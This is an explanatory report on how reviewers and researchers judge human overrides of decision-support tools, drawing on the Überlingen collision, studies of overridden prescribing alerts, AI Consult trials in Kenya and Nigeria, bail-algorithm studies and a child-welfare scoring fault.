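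1. The reviewer sees the situation without the system's recommendation or the operator's decision. She writes down what she would do and how large she thinks the risk is.
2. She sees the recommendation and whatever the deployer knew about its reliability, and records whether she changes her mind.
3. She sees what the operator did and why, and judges whether it was defensible in the time available.
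4. She learns the outcome. She can add comments but can't change her earlier answers.
5. A second reviewer goes through the same steps without seeing the first reviewer's answers.

The reviewer needs to see the recommendation before giving a verdict because the operator had it as evidence. In the overload case, the warning multiplied the odds by nine, and a reviewer who never learned of it would find almost any override reasonable. Hiding the recommendation at first lets her form her own view, but this may not be enough. Physicians who judged heart sounds before seeing an AI's advice still followed the advice when it was wrong.

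The files should include decisions that turned out well. If every file ends in an accident, reviewers will guess the outcome without being told. A deployer could mix each failed override with five that caused no harm, along with some cases where the person accepted the system's recommendation.

Blind review has other weaknesses. The person who prepares the file may know the outcome and highlight the clues that pointed to it, so it is better to copy a standard set of records for every case. Reviewers will also recognise a blackout that was in the news. Blind review takes more time, which may limit it to serious cases and a sample of the rest. A deployer can find out whether it is worth the effort by telling some reviewers the outcome at the start and comparing their verdicts with those of reviewers who weren't told.

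Once the verdict on an override is recorded, the outcome can help check the risk estimate. One overload after an override at 4.5% risk is little evidence that the estimate was wrong. But if 30 of the 199 warnings with a sensor fault turned out to be true, instead of about nine, the fault was much weaker evidence of a false warning than the deployer believed. The deployer should then tell its dispatchers to stop relying on sensor faults, but those who had relied on the old figure would still have acted reasonably.

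### When a fixed rule works better

Some decisions leave no time for weighing evidence. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which warns pilots about nearby aircraft. If two aircraft equipped with it are about to collide, the crews receive instructions called resolution advisories, one to climb and the other to descend. TCAS is decision support because the pilots carry out the manoeuvre themselves, though it is not usually described as AI.

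On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by BFU, the German accident investigator, air traffic control in Zurich noticed too late that the aircraft were getting too close. The controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend, but TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, told them to climb. One crew member pointed out the TCAS instruction, and another replied that the controller was guiding them down. They kept descending. TCAS had also told the Boeing's crew to descend, and they began to do so about two seconds later. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the Boeing's crew received that instruction.

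The Tupolev's crew had started to descend before TCAS told them to climb. Learmount writes on the aviation news site FlightGlobal that the controller repeated his instruction to descend seven seconds after the advisory, which may have confirmed the crew's decision. The crew also ignored a later advisory to climb faster.

The override was incorrect, but whether it was reasonable depends partly on how well the crew had been trained. The BFU named their decision to continue descending as an immediate cause of the accident, but also found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. Albright (2012), in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, notes that US rules told pilots to follow TCAS over a controller, while the international rules did not address the conflict. Without a clear rule, the crew could reasonably have expected a controller with radar to know more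 about the traffic than they did. But if they had been taught how TCAS coordinates two aircraft, they should have realised that an instruction to climb probably meant the other aircraft was descending.

The BFU concluded that pilots should not have to make this judgement. FlightGlobal quotes its view that TCAS allows only one procedure after a resolution advisory (RA), "and that is to follow the generated RA". *Investigation Report May 2004*, a copy of the BFU's text on a pilots' forum, explains that if a crew stopped to consult the controller or check other instruments, too little time might remain to avoid a collision.

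A fixed rule also lets each crew rely on the other. A pilot who sometimes ignores advisories is unpredictable, which makes the system less safe even if the pilot's judgement is usually good. If each crew independently ignored one advisory in ten, at least one of the two crews would ignore its advisory in 19% of encounters (1 − 0.9²). A crew that followed its advisory could then fly into the path of one that had not, as happened at Überlingen.

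The rule still needs exceptions. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, says advisories take precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground. Pilots can learn a short list like this in advance, but a longer one would bring back the delay the rule is meant to prevent.

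When the rule is clear, an auditor of a pilot's decision mainly has to establish whether the pilot followed it and whether an exception applied. Hindsight has less influence because the standard existed before the accident. The people who wrote the rule are responsible for it. They had an early warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people came within 35 feet of each other, according to Albright. A trainee controller had given one of the crews an instruction that conflicted with TCAS.

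A dispatcher using GridOptions, by contrast, has an evening to compare plans, may know things the software doesn't, and can often change the plan the next day if the forecast was wrong. A rule that she must always follow the tool would waste her knowledge, so it is better to judge her decisions case by case.

For an urgent overload warning, a control room can combine the two approaches. Before the winter, its engineers could calculate which sensor faults have a likelihood ratio below one ninth and list them. A dispatcher with two minutes to decide could then reject the warning if the log showed a listed fault and redispatch otherwise, without doing any calculation. If the dispatcher rejected the warning and the line overloaded, the auditor would check whether the fault was on the list and whether the engineers had good grounds for listing it. The deployer would be responsible for a mistake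 in the list, unless the dispatcher had known about it.

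## What have case-by-case reviews of overrides found?

Much of the published evidence on individual overrides comes from prescribing software. When a doctor orders a medicine electronically, the software checks the order against the patient's record and may warn of an allergy, a dangerous combination or a dose too high for weak kidneys. The doctor can change the order or override the warning. Researchers later read the patient's chart and judge whether the override was "appropriate", which means roughly what "reasonable" means for a dispatcher.

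Most of these systems are older and apply fixed rules that experts wrote. The studies still show how people respond to frequent warnings and how far reviewers can trust their own verdicts. Newer studies from Kenya and Nigeria cover advice from language models.

### How a review works

Suppose a doctor prescribes sildenafil to a patient who takes nitroglycerin, a combination that can make blood pressure fall sharply. She overrides the warning and selects "will monitor as recommended". Her hospital has logged thousands of overrides like this one, so researchers sample a few hundred.

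Next, they write criteria for each type of alert, usually from guidelines and their own clinical experience. Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014) reviewed kidney-related alerts in three steps in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*. They checked six months of kidney tests, looked in the record for evidence of the doctor's stated reason for the override, and checked whether the doctor had monitored the patient's response or tried a substitute. They revised the criteria until reviewers agreed on more than 90% of 50 trial cases.

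Clinicians then apply the criteria to the charts, and at least some charts go to two reviewers who work independently. Researchers measure their agreement with **kappa**, which allows for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two pharmacists each call 80% of overrides appropriate at random, they will agree on 68% of cases (0.8² + 0.2²). If they actually agree on 92%, kappa is (0.92 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.75. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

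Some studies also search the charts for injuries after the override. The people who judge whether the medicine caused an injury should not know whether reviewers found the override reasonable, because knowing could influence their judgment.

### From 29% to 100% appropriate

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. Doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts, and reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. For drug interactions, the share judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%. These ranges are approximate because eight of the studies have no appropriateness figure in the review's table, and the table lists a rate of 12% for kidney alerts although the text gives 27% as the lowest.

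Reviewers' judgments of overrides differed widely across three studies. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs* (2013), Slight, Seger and colleagues examined drug-interaction alerts in 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals and judged 158 of 496 overrides inappropriate. Cho and colleagues studied kidney-related alerts in the same practices over the same three years and judged 85 of 289 overrides appropriate. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022), Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues reviewed alerts from two hospitals in Riyadh and judged 244 of 307 overrides appropriate.

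| Study | Share of alerts overridden | Overrides reviewed | Judged appropriate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight and colleagues | 60% | 496, all from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates | 68% | 0.84, for whether doctors did what they had promised |
| Cho and colleagues | 78% | 289, about two-thirds from the 25 with the highest override rates | 29% | 0.93 |
| Alsaidan and colleagues | 95% | 307, spread across ten types of alert | 79% | 0.71, in a pilot |

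The two Harvard studies make the most revealing comparison. They share a setting, a period and most of their researchers, and both drew heavily on frequent overriders, yet one found overrides appropriate more than twice as often as the other. Differences in alert type and review criteria probably explain most of the gap. Slight and colleagues first screened pairs of medicines, and usually judged an override inappropriate if the pair carried a recognised serious risk. Cho and colleagues checked whether each patient's kidney tests and history supported the prescription, which gave them more grounds for judging an override inappropriate.

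Sampling affected all three results. Slight and colleagues' figure describes the prescribers who overrode most often, so it can't be applied to the other doctors in those practices. In Riyadh, warnings about duplicate medicines made up about 80% of all alerts but only 37 of the 307 overrides that researchers reviewed. If the rate of appropriate overrides for each alert type held across the whole hospital system, about 87% of all overrides would be appropriate, rather than 79%.

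A hospital that looked only at that higher overall figure would have no reason to investigate the most dangerous cases. Reviewers approved only 23 of 37 overrides of ordinary drug-allergy warnings. Doctors overrode more than 11,000 such warnings in two and a half years, so if the sample is typical, about 4,000 of those overrides were inappropriate, though 37 cases are too few for a precise estimate.

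Two reviewers can agree on most cases and still be using the wrong criteria. They also rely on the same chart, so if a doctor discussed the risk with her patient but didn't write it down, both will miss it.

### Harm in intensive care

An inappropriate override does not always injure a patient. Poly and colleagues summarise a study by Wong's research team of intensive-care patients in 2016 and 2017. Possible or definite adverse drug events followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 of every 100 appropriate ones. After an inappropriate override, the odds of an event were about six times as high in a statistical model, and patients stayed in intensive care about two days longer.

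The difference suggests the reviewers' criteria identified real danger. It doesn't prove that the overrides caused the harm, because a frail patient may be harder to prescribe for safely and also more likely to deteriorate. Nearly all the events were possible rather than definite drug injuries. The longer stays are especially hard to interpret, since the sickest patients stay longest anyway.

Some appropriate overrides were followed by harm, while more than four in five inappropriate overrides were not. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) describes an earlier study by the same team, which reviewed more than 47,000 overridden alerts and identified seven adverse drug events. Adverse events were also more likely after inappropriate overrides in that study, but seven events are too few to measure the difference well.

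### When a high override rate counts against the system

**Alert fatigue** is the loss of attention caused by receiving many warnings that don't matter. Suppose a doctor gets 100 alerts a day, five of them important, and reading each one takes 15 seconds, or 25 minutes in total. If she dismisses every alert unread, she saves that time but misses the five that matter, and reviewers will still judge 95% of her overrides appropriate. A high appropriateness rate therefore doesn't show that anyone considered the warnings.

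This habit could easily form at the Riyadh hospitals. Their software produced 323 alerts for every 100 medicines ordered for inpatients. To give nine milligrams of warfarin, a doctor had to combine tablets of different strengths, which could set off several duplicate warnings for one dose.

Alsaidan and colleagues judged the display of each alert separately from the override and found that 80% of the alerts had appeared as the software's rules specified. An alert that follows its rule can still be useless for the patient, so the hospital may have to change the rule.

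Intensive-care data from Wong's team show that worse alerts can raise the share of doctors' overrides judged appropriate. In the table compiled by Poly and colleagues, reviewers judged 27% of kidney-alert overrides appropriate in 2009–2011 and 87.5% in 2016–2017. Between those periods, the hospital replaced its own carefully adjusted software with a commercial product. Many of the new kidney alerts concerned electrolytes such as potassium, which the old software had left out, and most were clinically unimportant. Doctors had more warnings they could safely ignore, so the rise is not evidence that their judgement improved.

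In *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit*, Wong, Wright and colleagues (2017) confirmed that the commercial system had much higher rates of both alerts and overrides. They found no harm in 43 cases where doctors had overridden a warning against combining two medicines. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because even if the true harm rate were almost 7%, there would be a 5% chance of finding no harm in 43 cases.

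Removing unimportant alerts doesn't prevent all unreasonable overrides. The practices that Slight and colleagues studied had already removed many unimportant drug interaction warnings, and doctors there accepted 40% of the rest. Reviewers judged almost a third of the sampled overrides unreasonable, including some that put patients at risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

Some prescribers override alerts often for reasons other than alert fatigue. Cho and colleagues found that prescribers who received more than 20 kidney alerts in three years overrode 90.5% of them, while the others overrode 70%. Fatigue could explain the difference, although 20 alerts in three years is not many. The prescribers who received more alerts may also have had more patients with long-standing kidney disease who were renewing a familiar medicine. Reviewers were much more likely to approve overrides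 for renewals than for new prescriptions.

An auditor who finds that doctors override 95% of alerts should therefore start by reviewing a sample of them. If most are irrelevant, retraining the doctors will help little. The hospital should turn off the irrelevant alerts or show them without interrupting anyone, then check whether doctors pay more attention to the rest.

### What the stated reasons are worth

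Software often prompts doctors to choose a reason for an override from a menu. Slight and colleagues compared these reasons with what the doctors did afterwards. Doctors had selected "will monitor as recommended" in 121 of the overrides that passed the initial screening, but according to the charts, they completed the monitoring in only 43. The researchers had set a deadline for each test, such as three days for methotrexate and two weeks for digoxin. Doctors who said they would adjust the dose did so in 21 of 35 cases.

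Across all the stated reasons, doctors carried out the expected action in 214 of the 338 overrides that Slight and colleagues called appropriate. If the definition of "appropriate" had required that action, the appropriateness rate would have fallen from 68% to 43%. An auditor should judge whether the override was reasonable separately from whether the expected action was carried out. Prescribing both medicines with a plan to test the patient's blood may have been reasonable, in which case failing to do the test was a separate mistake, possibly by someone else.

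*An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a hospital in Medina overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020. Their most common reason, at 33%, was "Will monitor as recommended." In hospitals that rely on this reason, many overrides may depend on promised monitoring that nobody has checked.

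Claims about the past are easier to test than promises. For the reason "Patient has already tolerated combination", Slight and colleagues checked whether enough time had passed for the newer medicine to build up in the body. It had in 63 of 78 cases. Cho and colleagues reviewed a similar reason for overriding kidney alerts and judged only 58 of 180 such overrides appropriate. They sometimes couldn't find evidence to support the reason. Even when it is true, it may not justify another prescription, because a patient may have taken a medicine for years without trouble while their kidneys slowly got worse.

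Many entries contain no reason. In Riyadh, doctors selected "no overridden reason selected" for 37.7% of overrides and "physician approved override" for another 43.4%, which only repeats that a physician overrode the alert. They typed something for fewer than 0.5% of overrides, and 68% of those typed entries were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

A doctor who gives no useful explanation for an override may still have had a good reason. In Slight and colleagues' study, doctors chose "other" as their reason 98 times and explained it only 18 times, but reviewers found a possible reason in the notes for 70 of the 80 unexplained cases. Often the patient had taken both medicines before. An auditor should read the chart before treating a blank field as evidence of carelessness. However, a reason a reviewer finds later may not be the doctor's actual reason.

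### AI Consult in Kenya

A language model can comment on a whole consultation, including the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment. AI Consult does this in clinics run by Penda Health in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. As clinicians work, the tool sends their notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can open or ignore. A red warning interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it before continuing but can leave the decision unchanged.

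Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared clinicians with and without AI Consult across 39,849 visits. Penda measured how often a visit was "left in red", meaning the model's last assessment of at least one part of the visit was still red. For clinicians without AI Consult, the software made the same assessments but didn't show them. At first the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so showing clinicians the warnings had made little difference.

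Penda then made the tool faster and more reliable, coached the clinicians, and told each one how her rate compared with her colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. Because Penda changed several things at once, nobody can tell how much of the fall came from coaching, faster warnings or pressure to agree. Korom and colleagues describe recognition and coaching rather than the discipline described in accounts of naviHealth's targets.

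The rate is an imperfect measure of good care. Independent physicians found treatment errors in 68.1% of visits where the treatment was left in red, but found none in almost a third. They also found errors in 33.6% of visits where the treatment ended green, so a clinician who always ended with a green treatment would still make many mistakes.

Overall, physicians who didn't know which clinicians had AI Consult found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group that had it. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the two groups. The physicians often disagreed with each other, with kappa ranging from 0.22 to 0.29. This is far below the figures for medication alerts, probably because judging a whole consultation leaves more room for opinion than applying a checklist to one prescription. OpenAI paid for the study, and its staff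 took part in the analysis.

A later randomised trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether patients did better when clinicians used AI Consult. It assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. Three of the trial's authors work at Penda and none at OpenAI. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the result was compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The trial found no serious harm from the tool and no clear benefit to patients, although a modest benefit remains possible.

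Expert reviewers also examined 1,000 red warnings from the trial:

| Question | Experts' findings |
|---|---|
| **Was the advice safe and appropriate?** | Definitely 49.4%; mostly 42.4%; neutral 4.0%; somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate 4.2% |
| **Did the clinician follow it?** | Fully 19.5%; partly 57.3%; not at all 23.2% |
| **Was the clinician's decision justified?** | Yes 28.4%; no 71.6% |

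Clinicians fully followed the advice in 195 cases and followed it partly or not at all in 805. The experts approved 284 decisions in total, so they must have approved between 89 and 284 of those 805, or 11% to 35%. The reviewers in Riyadh approved 79% of overrides. Most of AI Consult's warnings were sound and therefore harder to reject with good reason, which probably explains much of the difference.

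The experts' verdict was severe, although about 98% of patients in the trial had no treatment failure. Many common illnesses get better even after a poor decision, and two weeks is too short to see the damage from untreated high blood pressure. Some clinicians may also have had reasons they didn't write down.

The average result can hide individual patients whom the tool helped. Michigan Public (2026) describes a child whom a clinician named Njeri would have sent home. Njeri credited AI Consult with helping her catch the problem, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis and began treatment. Njeri followed a useful warning, but one case can't show how often that happens.

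### Better notes or better care

In the AI Consult trial, experts rated the AI group's notes as more complete and its recorded diagnoses and treatment plans as more appropriate. Yet the trial found no significant improvement in the use of antibiotics or malaria medicines, or in the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure. A tool that comments on notes may improve the notes more than the care, which could mislead anyone who reviews charts.

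*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined 660 patients and drafted a plan for each, then revised it after receiving advice from a language model. A physician examined the same patients separately and provided all the treatment. For 491 of the visits, the physicians later compared the original and revised plans without knowing which was which.

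The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic physicians who saw only written notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory results showed that the advice had mixed effects on testing. It led health workers to drop malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to order more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections.

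Abaluck and colleagues also looked at which recommendations health workers followed. The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and those on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a health worker's plan away from the physician's choice as towards it. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and overrode the rest, but they were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

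The study is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and many of the patients had problems outside a health worker's usual job. The health workers also knew that their plans would not affect anyone's treatment, so they may have taken less care than usual. Even so, the disagreement between the two groups of physicians is a problem for any review based on charts. If a health worker never asked about a symptom, the notes can look consistent even when the diagnosis is wrong. Where the stakes justify the cost, a hospital can have a second clinician examine a sample of patients on the same day, while the evidence is still available.

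## Do overrides improve decisions overall?

A court or hospital that lets its staff override a system needs to know whether their overrides lead to better results than following the advice every time. Reviewing overrides one by one can't show this, because a reviewer may find most of them defensible even if the advice would have worked better on average. Much of the research concerns bail, where a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial.

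### The outcomes nobody sees

Suppose an algorithm assesses 1,000 defendants and recommends releasing 800 and detaining 200. A judge detains 100 of the 800 and releases 100 of the 200. The table shows how many of the people she released committed misconduct, meaning they missed a court date or were arrested for a new crime.

| Algorithm's advice | Judge releases | Judge detains |
|---|---|---|
| **Release** | 700 people; 105 commit misconduct (15%) | 100 people; outcome unknown |
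| **Detain** | 100 people; 30 commit misconduct (30%) | 100 people; outcome unknown |

Misconduct was twice as common among people she released against the advice as among those she released in line with it. The algorithm had rated the first group high-risk, so their rate would probably have been higher whoever released them, and the difference doesn't show that her overrides were bad. None of the 100 people she detained against the advice committed misconduct, but they were in jail, so that result doesn't show that those overrides were good.

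A fairer comparison is with what would have happened if she had always followed the algorithm. She would still have released 800 people. Of the 135 cases of misconduct that followed her decisions, 105 would have happened anyway and the other 30 would not. But some number *x* of the 100 people she detained against the advice would have committed misconduct, making the algorithm's total 105 + *x*. Her overrides therefore reduced misconduct if *x* is above 30 and increased it if *x* is below 30.

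Nobody can observe *x*, because the decision determines which outcomes become visible. This is the **selective labels** problem. Without more evidence, *x* could be anything from 0 to 100, so her overrides could have done anything from causing 30 extra cases to preventing 70. Grid forecasts largely avoid the problem, because the dispatcher learns the evening's demand whether or not she accepted the forecast.

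### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Some courts assign cases to judges roughly at random. Each judge then gets a similar mix of defendants, so a lenient judge's results show what the people a strict judge detains would have done if released. Suppose a colleague of the judge in the example receives 1,000 similar defendants and releases all 800 whom the algorithm recommends releasing, and 125 of them commit misconduct. If the first judge had released all of her 800, about 125 of them would have committed misconduct too. There were 105 cases among those of the 800 she did release, so *x* is about 125 − 105 = 20, and her overrides led to about ten more cases than following the algorithm's advice would have.

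If no judge releases everyone in the group, researchers have to estimate the misconduct rate for full release by extending the trend across judges. Suppose judges who release 80% of the group see misconduct among 13% of those released, and judges who release 90% see 14%. A straight line through these points gives 15% for releasing everyone, provided the trend continues.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used this method on 37,855 cases from a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The city's 62 bail judges saw risk scores from 1 to 6, and the algorithm recommended detention for the 16% of defendants with the highest score for new crime. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of those to release, or 18% overall.

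For each judge, the researchers estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as the judge did, starting with the lowest scores. They kept the share the same because a judge who prefers to release more people is not necessarily worse at assessing risk. On average, the misconduct rate among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and about 69% did worse than if they had released the same share at random. The 69% is a rough estimate, and the true figure could plausibly be from about 41% to 97%.

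Angelova and colleagues also estimate that releasing every defendant could lower the misconduct rate among those released from 15.9% to 14.7%. However, the number of misconduct cases would probably rise. The judges released 83% of defendants, so a 15.9% rate means about 13 cases per 100 defendants, compared with nearly 15 if all 100 were released. Releasing everyone would therefore keep 17 more people out of jail and add one or two cases of misconduct.

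The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. The better judges overrode it about as often as the others, so their override rates would not have identified them. In a survey, they reported giving more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker judges reported giving more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the "better" group included every judge whose estimated chance of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, and some of them probably did worse.

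The result depends on three assumptions: that the court assigned judges at random within each shift, that the researchers extended the trends correctly, and that judges should care only about misconduct. Without the random assignment, Angelova and colleagues could conclude only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The assumption about judges' aims is reasonable in this city, where the law requires judges to consider only misconduct. The result was also almost the same, at 91%, when the researchers weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society. But the method would be less suitable for sentencing, where judges may have several aims.

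The 2023 paper was a working paper that had not been peer reviewed, but Angelova and colleagues report the same 90% and 10% in the version listed by the *Review of Economic Studies*. They also cite similar evidence from outside the courts, a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li which found that hiring managers who often overrode an algorithm ended up with worse hires.

### Showing the advice in only some cases

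A court can also show judges the advice in randomly chosen cases and withhold it in the rest. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. The county used the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that scores arrested people by their age and criminal history. The tool recommended either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

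Showing the advice in randomly chosen cases lets researchers measure a change in errors without knowing how many errors there were. Suppose there are 1,000 cases with the advice and 1,000 without it, and 750 people in each group would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. The researchers don't know this number, but they know it is about the same in both groups. If 600 of these people get signature bonds without the advice and 620 get them with it, then 20 fewer people get unnecessary cash bail because of the advice, whatever the total was. The researchers can directly count the other type of error, giving a signature bond to someone who then commits misconduct, because they can observe that misconduct.

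This reasoning also depends on the advice affecting people's behaviour only through the judge's decision. It would fail if people became more careful to attend court because judges told them their scores. It would also fail if seeing the advice in one case affected decisions in later cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make such carry-over less likely, which left 1,891 cases.

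| | Advice withheld | Advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Cases** | 943 | 948 |
| **Tool recommended cash bail** | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| **Judge ordered cash bail** | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| **Judge and tool disagreed** | 30.1% | 24.5% |

Judges agreed with the tool slightly more often when they saw its advice, but they ordered cash bail about as often as without it and did not make significantly fewer errors. The advice did not make them noticeably better at choosing which recommendations to reject. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect on decisions. It found tentative signs that the advice made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores.

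Nobody in the trial followed the tool automatically, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how well it would have done alone. The range covers the best and worst possible outcomes for people whom the tool would have given a signature bond but the judge gave cash bail. Even with this uncertainty, the tool would have imposed significantly more unnecessary cash bail than the judges did. Its overall error rate was also significantly higher when the researchers looked only at new violent crime.

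The judges in Wisconsin did better than the tool, while most of those in Angelova and colleagues' study did worse than the algorithm. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers measured success. The Wisconsin comparison treats one unnecessary cash bail as equal to one missed case of misconduct. Only about 5% of the people in the data were linked to a new violent crime, so on that measure almost any decision-maker who orders less cash bail will make fewer errors. The tool recommended cash bail more often than the judges ordered it, so it could have done worse even if it ranked people by risk as well as they did. Angelova and colleagues removed this effect by comparing judges and algorithm at the same release rate.

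Ben-Michael and colleagues also used interim data and presented their results as an illustration of the method, not as the trial's final findings. A newer paper, *Triage Score* (2026), uses a randomised trial in Utah to compare judges alone, judges with the tool, and the tool alone. It gives a single estimate for the tool alone instead of a range, but only by assuming that no hidden factor affected both the judges' decisions and the outcomes. This assumption is more plausible than usual because the researchers had all the information available to the judges.

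Recommendations can also change decisions without giving the judge new information. Alex Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%. The results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge expects from a decision. For example, a judge may expect less blame for a release that the algorithm supported. The effect across all cases could still be small. The research review *Man and Machine* (2026) concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

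### A fault in a child welfare tool

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, showed child welfare staff wrong risk scores, which would be unethical to do deliberately as an experiment. Screeners on the county's hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that gives most calls a score from 1 to 20, based on the risk that a child will be removed from home or that someone will call about the child again. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the tool labels the investigation "mandatory", and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to decline it.

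Because of the fault, some database queries returned zero when they should have found something in a family's records. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those the screeners had seen. Most of the displayed scores were close to the recalculated ones, but some were far off. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. If they had relied on the score alone, the two rates would have been the same.

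Screeners also investigated 66% of all calls with the "mandatory" label, but only 57% of those that had it by mistake. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high elsewhere on the scale. Introducing the tool did change which calls they investigated. They investigated 71% of calls whose recalculated scores warranted the mandatory label, up from 58% before the tool.

The comparison assumes that the screener should have seen the recalculated score, which may be wrong for some calls because information such as the identity of the suspected perpetrator could change as a case developed. An investigation might itself produce such changes, so the displayed score could look too low because the screener had chosen to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered less than the fault. The fault was also not random, since a false zero could only affect families who had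 something in their records. The study is therefore stronger evidence that screeners used other information than it is of exactly how much a wrong score changes a decision.

Later decisions suggest the screeners were often right. Among investigated calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case in more than half of those whose displayed score was too low and in 15% of the others. But this evidence also has the selective labels problem, because nobody visited the families whose calls the screeners declined.

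The screeners could look up the correct records in the county's data system and had learned to do the job before the tool existed. Other operators may lack these advantages. Physicians in the heart-sound experiment had no second source to check, which may help explain why so few of them noticed that the AI was failing. The Allegheny result also concerns scores that the software miscalculated, so it doesn't show that screeners could recognise a correctly calculated score that was a poor prediction.

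### Swapping decisions between similar cases

People can know something useful that an algorithm doesn't and still make worse decisions overall. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) developed a test for such knowledge and tried it on emergency-room doctors' decisions about whether to admit patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. A standard formula, the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, estimates these patients' risk from nine facts, including pulse, blood pressure and blood test results.

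The test has three steps:

1. Pair patients who look the same to the algorithm, ideally with identical values for all nine facts.
2. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the doctors' decisions about the two patients. Then count the errors across all pairs.
3. Repeat the second step many times and see how often the shuffled decisions are as accurate as the real ones.

Suppose two patients have identical values for the nine facts. The doctor admits the first, who turns out to need urgent treatment, and sends home the second, who recovers without any. Swapping these decisions creates two errors. If the doctor had only the nine facts, she couldn't have told the patients apart, and over many pairs the swaps would remove errors as often as they created them.

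Alur and colleagues used records of 3,617 patients from three hospitals. In a run with 1,000 pairs, most swaps left the number of errors unchanged because both patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. Of the other 44 swaps, 42 increased errors and two reduced them. If each of these 44 had been equally likely to increase or reduce errors, the chance of a result at least this favourable to the doctors would be about one in 18 billion.

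The doctors therefore passed, which means they were using relevant information that no algorithm could extract from those nine facts. They might have considered whether a patient took blood thinners, which the score leaves out. A hospital could try adding such facts to the algorithm as well as relying on doctors to notice them.

The doctors passed, but their decisions were right for 55% of patients, while a rule that admitted only patients with a score above 7 would have been right for 79%. That rule, however, would have sent home 27% of the patients who needed hospital care, while the doctors sent home about 1%. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have missed about 2% of the patients who needed care and been right for 60% of all patients. The doctors had useful knowledge, but they also admitted many patients who could safely have gone home.

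People who fail the test may have no extra knowledge, or there may be too few informative pairs to detect it. With 100 pairs of patients, only six swaps mattered, and although five of them increased errors, the result fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. A hospital that had stopped there might have wrongly concluded that its doctors added nothing. Alur and colleagues warn against treating the test as a recommendation to automate, since there can be other reasons to want a person to decide.

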